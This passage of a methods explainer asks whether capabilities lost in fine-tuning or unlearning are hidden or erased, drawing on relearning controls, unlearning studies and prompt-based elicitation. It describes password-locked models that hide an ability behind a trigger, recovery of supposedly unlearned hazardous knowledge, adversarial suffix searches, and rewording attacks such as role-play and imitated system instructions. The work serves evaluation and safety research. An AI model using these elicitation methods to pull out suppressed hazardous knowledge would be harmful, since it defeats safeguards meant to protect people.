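Here $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state. The shared margin $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{sh}}$ measures how far the shared direction favours the correct answer over the network's current prediction, averaged over the new facts. The individual margin $\bar{\gamma}_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. Everything outside the inner brackets is positive, so the sign of the expression inside them determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

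The shared margin soon drops close to zero, since a shared push can move the new facts into the right half but can't distinguish among the answers there. Suppose it is zero, with $\sigma = 1$ and $s = 2$. If the individual margin is −1, because the network is still confidently wrong about the new facts, the bracket equals 2 and the shift grows, whereas if the margin is +1, the bracket equals −2 and the shift shrinks. Without normalization, the equation reduces to $\dot{s} = \alpha\,\bar{\gamma}_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term that would reverse the shift once it has formed. A fuller version of the equation that doesn't assume equal lengths tracked the measured shift to within 1% of its range.

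Removing any one ingredient broke the sequence of collapse, recovery and erosion. As the keys became less similar, the collapse slowed until only gradual forgetting remained. Forgetting was also gradual when the new answers came from both halves. The old hidden states still moved together, and nearly as far, but the push toward one of the halves was ten times weaker. When normalization was removed or replaced with a different nonlinear step, recall of A collapsed and never recovered.

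Even with all the conditions for recovery in place, recall of A returned to only about 56%. The force that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts shrink, so the reversal stops before it is complete. The readout also keeps some bias toward the new answers, and freezing it during fine-tuning raised the recovered recall to 61%.

The rest of the loss comes from a separate drift in each old fact's hidden state. A new fact's key overlaps slightly more with some old keys than with others, so each old hidden state also moves in its own direction. Nothing in the equations reverses this drift, which continues for as long as the new facts produce errors. The drift resembles the slow loss of representations in the artificial grammar, but it isn't purely random. When the network got a fact from A wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer to the new fact with the most similar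 key as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact. The drift also erodes set B, which the common shift doesn't affect.

Preventing the collapse does not prevent the erosion. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared part of the update at every training step, recall of A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45%, no better than the 51% in the ordinary run. Mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the fine-tuning data raised the lowest point reached by recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, much as Hinton and Plaut would have predicted, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%.

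### Subtracting the shift in a transformer

A simple network can reproduce a pattern for reasons that don't apply to a transformer, so Palit and colleagues looked for the common shift in the transformers trained on biographies. For each fact in A, they measured how the answer scores changed from before fine-tuning, then split that change into the average for all facts about the same attribute and a remainder specific to that fact.

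Subtracting the average change, which left only the drift specific to each fact, removed the collapse in both transformers. In the transformer with feedforward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. In the one with only attention layers, recall was nearly perfect at that point and then declined slowly. Keeping only the average change produced a shallower collapse than the real one, followed by a recovery. The average change brings many old facts close to being forgotten, and the drift specific to each fact then makes recall fail.

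This is good evidence that the shift causes the collapse, since the correction adds no information about which answer belongs to which person. The correction is less useful as a general way to recover hidden facts, because it requires the earlier checkpoint's scores and a set of old facts to average over.

### A pretrained language model

The biographies were designed to meet the conditions for a reversible collapse. To test a model trained on ordinary text, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on new facts. They tracked its recall of 422 real-world facts, which was 87% at the start. The new facts were either about invented people, with randomly assigned details such as employer and city, or about real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, no new answer began with the same token as an answer to a tracked fact.

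Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93% within 30 steps, although none of them was in the training data and the model had learned nothing new about them. In the cases that improved, the model had already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers, but it had ranked a continuation that wasn't an answer higher still. Training on documents full of plainly stated facts led it to complete these sentences with answers instead.

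Recall of the old facts then fell with both kinds of new facts. With invented people, it dropped to 28% at step 80, when the model recalled only 3% of the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, then declined again. With real products, it never recovered, falling from 73% at step 80 to 55% at step 400, by which time the model recalled every new fact.

The proposed explanation is that a product's name gives clues about its maker, as when a car's name suggests a carmaker. The shared direction therefore still helps the model choose among the new answers, and training creates no pressure to reverse the shift. An invented person's name gives no such clues. The explanation fits the theory, but Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

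The researchers also tested more directly whether a common shift was hiding the old facts. The change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. If all the new facts produce the same shift, that shift should dominate the largest pattern, known as the top singular direction. The researchers removed this pattern from the change in each of 112 weight matrices and left the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged.

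| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts recalled after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size did not affect recall of the old facts. With real products, the edit restored most of the facts that had seemed permanently lost, so even a steady decline with no recovery can be mostly a loss of access.

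The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it might have just returned the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues tested this by comparing edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of the new facts. When both recalled 34% of the facts about products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. The unedited model did not match the edited model's combined recall of old and new facts at any point in fine-tuning.

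### When to test, and what to compare

A tester should follow several checkpoints after an ability fades and choose them by how much of the new material the model has learned, because the step at which the ability is weakest varies with the training settings. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size in the attention-only transformer, the ability reached its lowest point anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the model always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point. That share also depends on the amount of new material. With 125 new people instead of 500, the model already recalled 89% of the new facts at the lowest point. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that the drop came after 200 steps at one learning rate and after 1,000 at a rate ten times lower, and that it was slight when each new task involved only a few people.

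The checkpoints need to continue well past the point where the model has learned the new material, because stopping too soon could miss the recovery or the erosion that follows it. A good score early in fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee that the capability will last, since OLMo's recall rose briefly before it collapsed.

Another useful distinction is whether the new data shift the old memories together or in different directions. A shared shift is likely when the new answers are all of a type that the old ability doesn't use, and it leaves the differences between the old memories mostly intact. If the earlier checkpoint is available, a tester can measure how much of the change in the model's scores is the same for all the old items. A simpler check is whether the correct answer still ranks first among the answers that belong to the old task. If it does, the model has probably kept most of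 the knowledge. If the old items have shifted in different directions and their rankings are scrambled, more training on the new data is unlikely to bring them back.

The faded pronoun rule shows how this check could apply to a skill. A common shift toward *he* would have made *she* less likely after every name but left a clear difference between Sue and Tom. But in the collapsed model, the signal for the name's gender had also faded, so a common shift can't fully explain the loss.

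## Choosing the comparison models and controls

When a little retraining restores a faded capability, it may have uncovered the capability or taught it again. General skills can also speed up new learning, as they did when Luo and colleagues' English-only model learned French. Fast recovery therefore doesn't show that the capability was latent unless the tester also knows how fast a model without it would have learned it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) give the lack of a reliable baseline as the main problem with using relearning time to test whether a model still holds knowledge that someone tried to remove.

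A tester should first plan the comparison models that need their own full training runs, which are a naive model and a model that once learned something related. The tester should then decide how to retrain all the models fairly and how many copies of each to train. Finally, the tester should check that the retraining can restore a capability that is known to be there.

### A speech model that lost its German

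Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) made most of these comparisons in *Lost but not erased*. Children adopted into another country usually lose their first language, but as adults they can relearn some of its sounds faster than people who never heard it. The usual explanation is a critical period in the developing brain. Plantinga and colleagues asked whether ordinary learning could produce the same effect in a network, which doesn't mature.

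The experiments used speech-recognition models with 109 million weights. The main example trained on German for 8,400 steps, by which point it got 13.8% of words wrong, and then trained only on French.

Each model has an encoder, which turns sound into internal activity, and a decoder, which turns that activity into text one token at a time. To track the loss of German, the researchers connected the changing encoder to the original German decoder. Within 4,000 steps of the switch, this combination's accuracy at predicting German tokens had fallen to 25.9%.

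The decoder sees the preceding text as well as the encoder's output, so it can guess many tokens without using the sound. When the researchers replaced the encoder's output with randomly shuffled input, the decoder still got 25.4% of tokens right. The model's accuracy had therefore fallen almost to that of a decoder that ignores the recording, though it was still far above random guessing from a vocabulary of 5,120 tokens. Anyone who claims that a capability has faded to chance needs to measure this baseline, because a model without the capability can score well above zero.

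Despite the low score, the encoder still held some information about German, but the old decoder could use it only in the form the German encoder had supplied. A linear probe trained on the encoder's activity identified German speech sounds more accurately than one trained on the activity of a model that had learned only French. The difference was largest in the first four of the encoder's 12 layers.

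### A naive model with equal total training

The naive model and the tested model should have the same total amount of training. Otherwise, one may learn faster simply because it has had more practice at the general task. Plantinga and colleagues compared a naive model trained only on French with a model trained on German and then French. After equal total training, the naive model reached 93.7% accuracy in French and the other reached 93.6%, so neither was a noticeably better speech recogniser. When the researchers then trained both on German, the model that had once known it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%).

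If the totals are equal, the comparison model has to train on something else while the tested model learns the capability. In the speech study, it trained on more French. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) equalized total training in one experiment but not in another. In the arithmetic experiment, they trained one model on data that included multiplication and division and gave the naive model extra web text instead, so both trained for 1,000 steps. In the language experiment, one model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, while the naive model trained on the English alone. A difference in how fast these two models later learn Korean could partly reflect the amount of earlier training. The equal step counts rule out that explanation in the arithmetic experiment.

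Lee and colleagues then took each model that had the ability and trained it to imitate its naive counterpart's outputs, until the two behaved almost identically even on Korean text or multiplication problems. In both experiments, the imitator still relearned the ability much faster than the naive model learned it. Networks with random weights trained to imitate the same outputs learned the ability at about the naive model's speed, so the imitation training did not cause the faster relearning. A comparison model therefore has to match the tested model in training history as well as behaviour.

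### A model that once learned something related

Comparison with a naive model cannot rule out that other early training would have helped just as much. The speech model might have relearned German quickly because it had started with a Germanic language, or with any second language. Plantinga and colleagues therefore trained another set of models on English and then French. These models had gone through the same kind of language switch as the tested model but had never been trained on German.

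The model that had started with German needed 12.8% fewer steps to reach the target than the models that had started with English (interval 10.9% to 14.8%). Combined with the first result, this means that if a French-only model needs 1,000 steps, a model that started with German needs 857 and one that started with English needs about 983. Starting with English would therefore have saved about 17 of the 143 steps, and the other 126 depended on having learned German. Dutch is closer to German than English is, so it would have made a stricter control and might have accounted for more of the saving.

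The related-language control was even more important for the researchers' other measure, which compared the internal activity of different models. They played 500 German recordings to each model and made a table of how similar its activity was for every pair of recordings. Two models' tables can be correlated even if the models encode the same information in different ways. The resulting score is 0% if a model resembles a German-only model no more than a French-only model does, and 100% if it resembles the German-only model as closely as two models trained on the same language resemble each other.

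Late in French training, the model that had started with German scored 8.3% in its first four layers (interval 2.9% to 13.7%), and the models that had started with English scored 6.3% (interval 2.4% to 10.2%). The two-point difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so most or all of the similarity could come from features that English and German share. Without the English models for comparison, it would have looked like a trace of German. Plantinga and colleagues conclude that this measure can't separate a specific trace of German from general transfer, and they rely on the relearning test for that.

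They also tried to find where the relearning advantage came from by swapping blocks of encoder layers between the models that had started with German and those trained only on French. Two networks can store the same information in different forms, so after each swap the researchers trained the edges of the transplanted block on French for 2,000 steps while keeping everything else fixed. They then trained the resulting hybrids on German. They compared hybrids only with other hybrids, because swapping layers might itself slow learning.

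Swapping the first four layers narrowed the gap the most. The paper's abstract states that the advantage disappeared, but the main text describes the loss as "a significant fraction" of it. The more cautious wording supports the conclusion that the early layers carried much of the advantage, but not that they carried all of it.

The head start was also small, since savings of 14% mean that the model still needed about 86% of the training that a naive model needs. The title's "not erased" is accurate in that a specific trace of German survived and made a measurable difference. But the model's German was much closer to erased than to suppressed, judging by how much training it took to restore.

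### The same retraining budget, tuned for each model

Every model should get the same retraining data, maximum number of steps and number of attempts at finding good settings. The best learning rate can differ between models, so using a single rate for all of them may be unfair.

Suppose the tested model reaches the target in 300 steps at a low learning rate and 400 at a high one, while the naive model needs 1,000 steps at the low rate and 500 at the high one. A tester who uses only the low rate will report savings of 70%. If each model trains at its own best rate, the tested model needs 300 steps and the naive model 500, so the savings are 40%.

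Lee and colleagues retrained each model at several learning rates and judged it by the rate that had restored the most after a given number of steps. The imitators relearned faster by this standard and also at every individual rate, so the choice of rate can't explain their advantage. Plantinga and colleagues describe only one relearning schedule, so separate tuning might change the 14%. In the original training, they kept the learning rate constant after its initial rise, because the falling rate that speech models usually use toward the end of training could have preserved traces of German.

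Trying too few retraining settings can also make a capability appear erased. Deeb and Roger examined a model that other researchers had treated with RepNoise, a method designed to make retraining fail. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered accuracy as high as they did by retraining the untreated original.

The optimiser can also give one model a hidden advantage. Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients, which carry information from earlier training into the next run. Zhou avoided this by starting every relearning run with a new optimiser. Each update also used all the relearning sentences for a fact at once, so the order of the data could not differ between runs.

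Some models don't reach the target within the step budget, and leaving them out would bias the results. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, tested whether knowledge would return in models that other researchers had trained to forget it. When a model failed to recover within the step budget, they kept it in the analysis as needing more than the full budget. The savings formula then gives a bound. For example, if the tested model needs 300 steps and the naive model hasn't reached the target after 1,000, savings are at least 70%.

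### Several seeds for every model

The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seeds produce different networks, which may learn at different speeds. With only one tested model and one naive model, a tester can't distinguish a small saving from this variation. Plantinga and colleagues trained at least three models for every combination of languages and training lengths, and the interval around their 14.3% reflects the variation between those models.

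Zhou encountered this variation when planning a test of whether two groups of facts had become equally hard for a model to recall. Zhou planned to treat the groups as equivalent if a measure of distance between the model's answer probabilities fell below 0.03. But models with identical histories and different seeds were 0.040 apart. The threshold would have rejected models that differed only by chance, so Zhou abandoned it. It is better to measure the distance between seeds before setting the threshold.

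Testing more questions doesn't make up for having few seeds. Zhou calculated uncertainty for each trained model by resampling the 192 test facts, which estimates how the result would vary with other facts but not with other training runs. Zhou acknowledges that three seeds are too few to estimate the variation between training runs.

With so few runs, the choice of which to exclude can also affect the result. Plantinga and colleagues dropped 5 of 93 models from the probe analysis because the probe did badly even on their middle layers. In the main German comparison, the exclusions removed two of the six models that had started with English. They may have been reasonable, but a tester should choose the exclusion rule before seeing the results.

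### A capability that is certainly there

If retraining restores nothing, the capability may be gone or the retraining may have been too weak. A *positive control* separates these explanations by applying the same retraining to a model that is known to have the capability but doesn't show it. If retraining fails on that model too, its failure on the model being studied is not evidence that the capability is gone.

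In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Good performance with the password shows that the ability is there, and the tester then tries to bring it out without the password.

The control should be about as hard to unlock as the real case might be. In an experiment with small models, Greenblatt and colleagues hid an ability behind a password, either by fine-tuning a model that already had the ability or by training a model with the password from the beginning. The models trained with the password from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock. A tester who checked the procedure only on the fine-tuned models might stop retraining too soon and conclude that a deeply hidden capability was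 gone. A password-locked model is also an imperfect stand-in for a model with a faded ability, because it keeps using the ability whenever the password appears, whereas a faded ability may have lost some of its parts.

Deeb and Roger made a positive control without a password. They taught a model invented people's birthdays while keeping the upper half of its layers fixed, so the facts had to go into the lower half. Then they fixed the lower half and trained the upper half to stop giving some of the birthdays while still giving the rest. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although the lower layers had not changed. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%, so retraining could recover facts that the model had been trained to selectively stop giving.

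A good test must also be able to give a negative result. Song and colleagues compared models in which an independent examination of the internals had found either deep or shallow deletion. Retraining revived 70% to 80% of the tested facts in the models with shallow deletion but at most 2.5% in those with deep deletion, so it doesn't restore facts in every model. A control built to have a known answer would give stronger evidence, because the examination of the internals could be wrong.

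### Testing facts that the retraining did not teach

For factual knowledge, a tester can avoid most of the problem of relearning by retraining the model on some of the lost facts and testing it on others that cannot be inferred from them. Zheng and colleagues did this with invented biographies, and Deeb and Roger designed a test of this kind for unlearning.

One way to test whether an unlearning method removes facts or only suppresses them is to apply it to a set of independent facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. If the method only suppressed the model's tendency to answer, retraining on some facts should weaken that suppression for the others too. If it removed the facts, learning when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain would not help the model answer correctly when asked when Pac-Man came out.

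Deeb and Roger applied this mainly to Llama 3 8B, retraining it on 628 facts and testing it on 157. The facts the model had learned in pretraining came from three sets of multiple-choice questions, which covered the years of 20th-century events, general academic subjects, and hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. They tested three unlearning methods. One raised the model's error on the unwanted facts, another disrupted its internal activity on them, and the third trained it on wrong answers. They tuned each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material.

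After retraining, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on the held-out facts. This 2024 result depends on a particular definition:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

It is important to retrain the original model too, because it may improve just by adapting to the question format. But the recovery rate, which divides the unlearned model's score by the original's, doesn't subtract correct guesses. The questions had four choices, so random guessing would get about 25% right. If the original model scored 75% and the unlearned one 66%, for example, the recovery rate would be 88%. Subtracting 25 points from each score would lower it to 41/50, or 82%. The finding that most of the knowledge was still there holds after this correction, but the correction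 matters more when the rate is low.

Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays that they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these was below 35% with two of the three methods, which is close to what guessing alone could produce, but it stayed high with the method that disrupts internal activity. The 88% therefore applies only to knowledge from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse, though they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

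This design works only if the retraining facts contain no information about the test facts. To check this for the birthdays, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned any of them. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, not far above guessing. Even a small flaw in the list of facts can reverse the result. An earlier version of the dataset contained a few names that appeared more than once with different birthdays, and with that version retraining seemed to recover the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

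Song and colleagues used held-out facts together with a naive model. They took models that were supposed to have forgotten a set of invented authors, retrained them on questions about some of those authors, and tested them on others. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned about any of these authors, and subtracted the share of its answers that improved enough to count as revived. This removes gains that come from learning the answer format or from accidental overlap between the facts.

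Testing on held-out facts doesn't work for most skills. Retraining a model on some multiplication problems teaches it to solve others, so good results don't show that the skill had survived. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability that would be hard to divide into independent parts. A poor result on held-out facts doesn't prove erasure either, because if training had hidden each fact separately, retraining on some would not recover the rest.

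### When a naive model is too expensive

For a large language model, a proper naive model would require a second pretraining run on data that doesn't teach the capability. If the capability consists of facts, the best substitute is to test the original model on facts held out of its training, because a naive model's score would come mostly from guessing. For skills, every alternative to a second run leaves out part of the comparison.

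Zhou's method saves compute when a tester can invent the associations. Instead of training a separate naive model, Zhou gave different facts different histories within the same model. In one example, the model learned that the element of an invented character, Myrorak, was zoridium. In the control version, the training data paired Myrorak with an unrelated code and zoridium with another character, so the model encountered both words but not the connection. Zhou then swapped the facts' roles in a second run to keep easy facts from favoring one group. This design measures only the advantage of having learned a particular connection. Any general head start helps both groups and cancels out, so savings may be smaller than against a separate naive model. The tester also has to set up the design before the model learns the facts.

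Another option is to train a network with random weights to imitate the faded model. Lee and colleagues found that such an imitator often learned the missing ability nearly as slowly as a model that had never had it. Imitation still takes a lot of computing, though, and works less well if the faded model occasionally shows the ability. In one arithmetic experiment, the imitated model still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right, and its imitator learned them faster than the naive model. Using such an imitator as a baseline would make savings look too small.

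A tester could also train small versions of both the faded model and the naive one. This makes it practical to run all the controls and several seeds, but the result may not hold at full size. The pronoun rule, for example, collapsed only in the smaller Pythia models.

If the developer saved a checkpoint from before the capability appeared, the tester only has to retrain it to use it as the baseline. But it lacks the general learning that came later, which will usually make savings look too large. A network with random weights exaggerates savings even more because it starts with no general skills. A public model from another developer may have more general knowledge, but its data and design will differ, and the tester may not know whether it ever had the capability. Using one could therefore make savings look too large or too small.

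Testers who retrain the original model, as Deeb and Roger did, still need a naive model to tell recovery from new learning. The original model only shows the most that retraining could be expected to restore. If the only comparison is an early checkpoint or another developer's model, a saving as small as the 14% in the speech study would be impossible to interpret, because a poor match between the models could explain it. A twentyfold difference would be much harder to explain that way.

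| Control | Alternative explanation it excludes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score with shuffled or missing input | What looks like remaining ability is guessing from other cues | A few test runs |
| Naive model with equal total training | General skill or extra practice made relearning fast | A full training run |
| Model that once learned a related ability | Similar early training would have helped as much | Another full training run |
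| Equal retraining budget, with learning rates tuned separately | The settings favoured one of the models | Several retraining runs per model |
| Several seeds | The difference is ordinary variation between runs | Multiplies the cost of every model above |
| Positive control with a hidden capability | Retraining failed because it was too weak | Fine-tuning a model, or a full run for a harder control |
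| Held-out facts | The retraining taught the model the tested answers | Compiling independent facts and checking them for leaks |

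## Testing with prompts, without changing the weights

Retraining tests need many controls because retraining can teach a model something new. Changing only the prompt avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. If a new wording brings an ability back, the ability was already in the weights, unless the prompt revealed the answer or the model answered correctly by chance. Prompting also takes little compute, and people who can't download the weights can still do it, so it is the sensible test to run first.

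Failing to elicit a capability with prompts is much weaker evidence than succeeding, because nobody can try every prompt. A tester who doesn't know the password may never unlock one of Greenblatt and colleagues' models. Prompting Luo and colleagues' networks with deleted grammar rules didn't revive those rules, even while the networks still represented them. A model may also rank the right answer first without giving it. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that, after unlearning, 14 of 23 models did this on most of the relevant questions.

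### Inferring the wrong task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed an early explanation of why rewording a prompt might work. In their account, a language model infers the task from the prompt, then applies the matching ability. Fine-tuning biases this inference toward the tasks in the new data, so the model may apply a new skill where it should use an old one.

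Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, write a similar idea as a sum:

$$P(r \mid i) = \sum_n p(r \mid c_n)\,p(c_n \mid i)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $r$ is the correct response, and each $c_n$ is one of the model's abilities. The term $p(c_n \mid i)$ is the chance that the instruction activates that ability, and $p(r \mid c_n)$ is the chance that the ability then produces the correct response.

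Suppose only one ability can produce the correct response. The instruction activates it 95% of the time, and it works 90% of the time when active, so accuracy is about 86%. If fine-tuning cuts activation to 10%, accuracy falls to 9%, but a better prompt could restore all the lost accuracy. If fine-tuning instead damages the ability so that it works only 10% of the time when active, accuracy falls to about the same level, and no prompt that merely activates the ability can raise it above 10%.

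Kotha and colleagues tested their hypothesis by translating prompts into other languages. Since most fine-tuning data is in English, a translated prompt looks less like that data but still requires the same skill. Translated prompts recovered some of the in-context learning that models had lost when fine-tuned to follow instructions, and some of the reasoning that other models had lost when fine-tuned on code. The recovery was partial, so some of the loss could still have been real damage.

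### Meaningless suffixes that restore answers

Sun and colleagues looked for stronger evidence in language models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They trained each model on a series of language tasks, then went back to tasks it had become much worse at. In some of the errors, the model seemed to be doing the wrong task. For example, one model was asked whether one sentence followed from another and answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a different task in the series.

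The researchers first gave the models the opening part of a correct chain of reasoning and let them finish it. This improved performance, but on two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 2 13B needed the first 40% of the reasoning to return reliably to its old level, and the smallest model needed 80%. Sun and colleagues judged that anything beyond the first 20% contained information about the answer. With 20% or less, the models with 7 and 13 billion weights recovered only partly, so the rest of the improvement could have come from copying the solution.

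They then searched for suffixes, strings of tokens with no obvious meaning, to add to the end of the instruction. For each task, they took 100 questions that the model had answered correctly before the later training and now got wrong. They searched for a separate suffix for each question by repeatedly swapping tokens to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = -\log p(T \mid I, S)$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $S$ is the suffix and $T$ is a target text that the researchers want the model to produce. The target was either the correct answer or the first fifth of a correct chain of reasoning. With these suffixes, the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Mistral 7B got all 100 right on one of the tasks.

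Sun and colleagues call this *pseudo forgetting* and conclude that the models had not lost the abilities. The recovery rate is impressive, but it doesn't establish that conclusion on its own.

The researchers included only questions that the model now got wrong, so the score could only go up. Several of the tasks have only two possible answers, so any change that switches the model to the other answer counts as a recovery. A model guessing at random on a two-choice question would be right at least once in four attempts 94% of the time. The suffix search also tries many candidates, though it doesn't guess at random. The model may also have answered some of the selected questions correctly by luck before the later training, in which case those answers were never evidence of an ability.

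A tester could check for this by adding random suffixes to the same questions, making as many attempts as the search does. The tester should also try the suffixes found by the search on questions that the model still gets right. If many of those answers become wrong, the suffixes are disturbing the model's choices more than restoring an ability.

The other weakness is that the search uses the correct answer, or reasoning that leads to it, so the suffix it finds may give the model the answer. The search was designed to find strings that steer a model toward a particular output, even if they look like nonsense to a person. Choosing one of three labels takes less than 2 bits of information, and a single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry up to 15. Stopping the target after the first fifth of the reasoning reduces the risk of leaking the answer, but a well-chosen opening may still point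 to one answer.

Sun and colleagues measured how much the wording of each model's reasoning overlapped with its reasoning before it forgot the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one task, the overlap after forgetting was 0.28 without a suffix and 0.29 with one, compared with 0.66 for a paraphrase of the old reasoning. This gives some reason for concern, because the suffix brought back the right answers but hardly made the reasoning more like the old reasoning. When the researchers instead mixed some old examples into the later training, the overlap was 0.44.

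Three further controls would help to settle whether the suffixes carry the answers:

- Search for suffixes that produce a chosen *wrong* answer. If these are as easy to find, success with the right answer says little about what the model knows.
- Search for one suffix for the whole task, using some of the questions, and test it on others. A fixed suffix can't contain the answers to questions that the search never used.
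- Run the same search on a naive model, which would show how much the suffixes can achieve without the earlier training.

Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly the models' reasoning depended on the instruction. The dependence was generally weaker when a forgetful model reasoned incorrectly, which fits the idea that it was not responding to the task it was given. But a model that had lost the ability might also use the instruction less, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

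### Answers that come and go between checkpoints

A model can also appear to lose the ability to answer a question because its answers are unstable. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning in some runs and worked solutions in others. They saved eight checkpoints from each run and tested them on mathematics and science questions.

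For between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions, depending on the model and the test, an earlier checkpoint was right and the last one was wrong. Li and colleagues call this *temporal forgetting*. These figures are shares of all the questions, although the paper's abstract describes them as shares of the final errors. As shares of the final errors, the same two results would be about 32% and 75%.

Random variation could produce much of the apparent forgetting. Suppose two checkpoints have the same ability, and each has an independent 50% chance of answering any of 100 questions correctly. On average, the first will get 25 questions right that the second gets wrong, and the second will get 25 right that the first gets wrong. A tester who looks only for losses will report that the model forgot a quarter of the questions, although its ability did not change.

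More checkpoints make the problem worse. If a question has the same chance $r$ of a correct answer at each of $T$ checkpoints, and the results are independent, then

$$P(\text{counted as forgotten}) = (1-r)\left[1-(1-r)^{T-1}\right]$$

The last checkpoint has to fail, and at least one of the earlier ones has to succeed. With $r = 0.5$, the probability of both is 25% for two checkpoints and almost 50% for eight.

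The 56.1% comes from a test of difficult science questions with four options each. The final model answered 25.3% correctly, about what guessing would give. Eight rounds of independent guessing would produce a forgetting score of 65%, higher than the 56.1% that Li and colleagues measured. This doesn't prove that the model was guessing, but the score alone isn't evidence that it lost anything. The 6.4% comes from mathematics problems, of which the final model solved 79.8%. Guessing is a less plausible explanation there, but unstable answers to borderline problems could still account for some of the forgetting score.

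Li and colleagues tried to limit the variation by having the models always choose the most probable next token, so that the same checkpoint would give the same answer each time. But small changes in the weights can still have large effects. If two tokens are almost equally probable early in a long solution, a tiny update can change which one the model chooses and so alter the rest of the solution. Answers to many questions did switch back and forth during training, as one would expect if they were this sensitive.

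In a stronger test, the researchers compared 64 answers to each problem from the last checkpoint of a reinforcement learning run with 64 answers spread over all eight checkpoints. The spread-out answers solved more problems at least once, by over 19 percentage points on one mathematics competition, 13 on another and 4 on a third. Both sets had the same number of attempts, so extra chances to get lucky can't explain the gains, and the checkpoints probably did differ in which problems they could solve. However, the largest gain is only about six problems, because that competition has 30, and all three comparisons used the same training run.

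Sampling from old checkpoints is a practical way to recover answers, but because it uses the old weights, it doesn't show that the last checkpoint still has the ability. To show that, a tester would have to sample the last checkpoint many times and estimate its success rate on each question. If an earlier checkpoint succeeds in half of its attempts and the last one in 3 out of 64, the last one can still produce the answer but does so much less often. If the last one never succeeds, the drop is real, but the ability could be either suppressed or erased. Selecting the apparently forgotten questions with one batch of samples and measuring them with another keeps lucky early answers from exaggerating the loss.

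### Rewording questions about removed facts

Rewording can also expose facts that unlearning was supposed to remove. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of an experiment on this by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A Microsoft Research post from November 2026, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, also presents the experiment. The researchers taught a language model with 3 billion weights about 200 invented authors, then used four training methods to remove what it had learned about two of them, a total of 40 questions and answers.

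Three of the methods seemed to work very well on a standard test, which compares the model's behaviour on the removed material with that of a model that never learned it. A score near 1 means the two are hard to tell apart. The three methods scored between 0.919 and 0.999, and the fourth, which disrupts the model's internal activity, scored 0.765.

Gupta and colleagues then used a second language model to reword each question in eight ways and to try again when an attempt failed. A third model compared each reply with the correct answer and scored it from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed. The researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

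| Form of the question | Recovery with the three methods that scored above 0.9 | Recovery with the method that disrupts internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | 82.5–90% | 87.5% |
| Imitation of system-level instructions | 85–90% | 87.5% |
| Role-play | 75–80% | 87.5% |
| Hypothetical framing | 77.5–85% | 82.5% |
| Direct request for the fact | 77.5–80% | 82.5% |
| Text to complete | 72.5–77.5% | 95% |
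| Structured reasoning | 60–65% | 82.5% |
| Multiple choice | 45–50% | 70% |
| Average | 72.8–75.3% | 84.3% |

eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in "up to 84.3% of tests". The number is correct, but it is the average for the method that did worst on the standard test. For the methods that had appeared to succeed, the average was about 75%.

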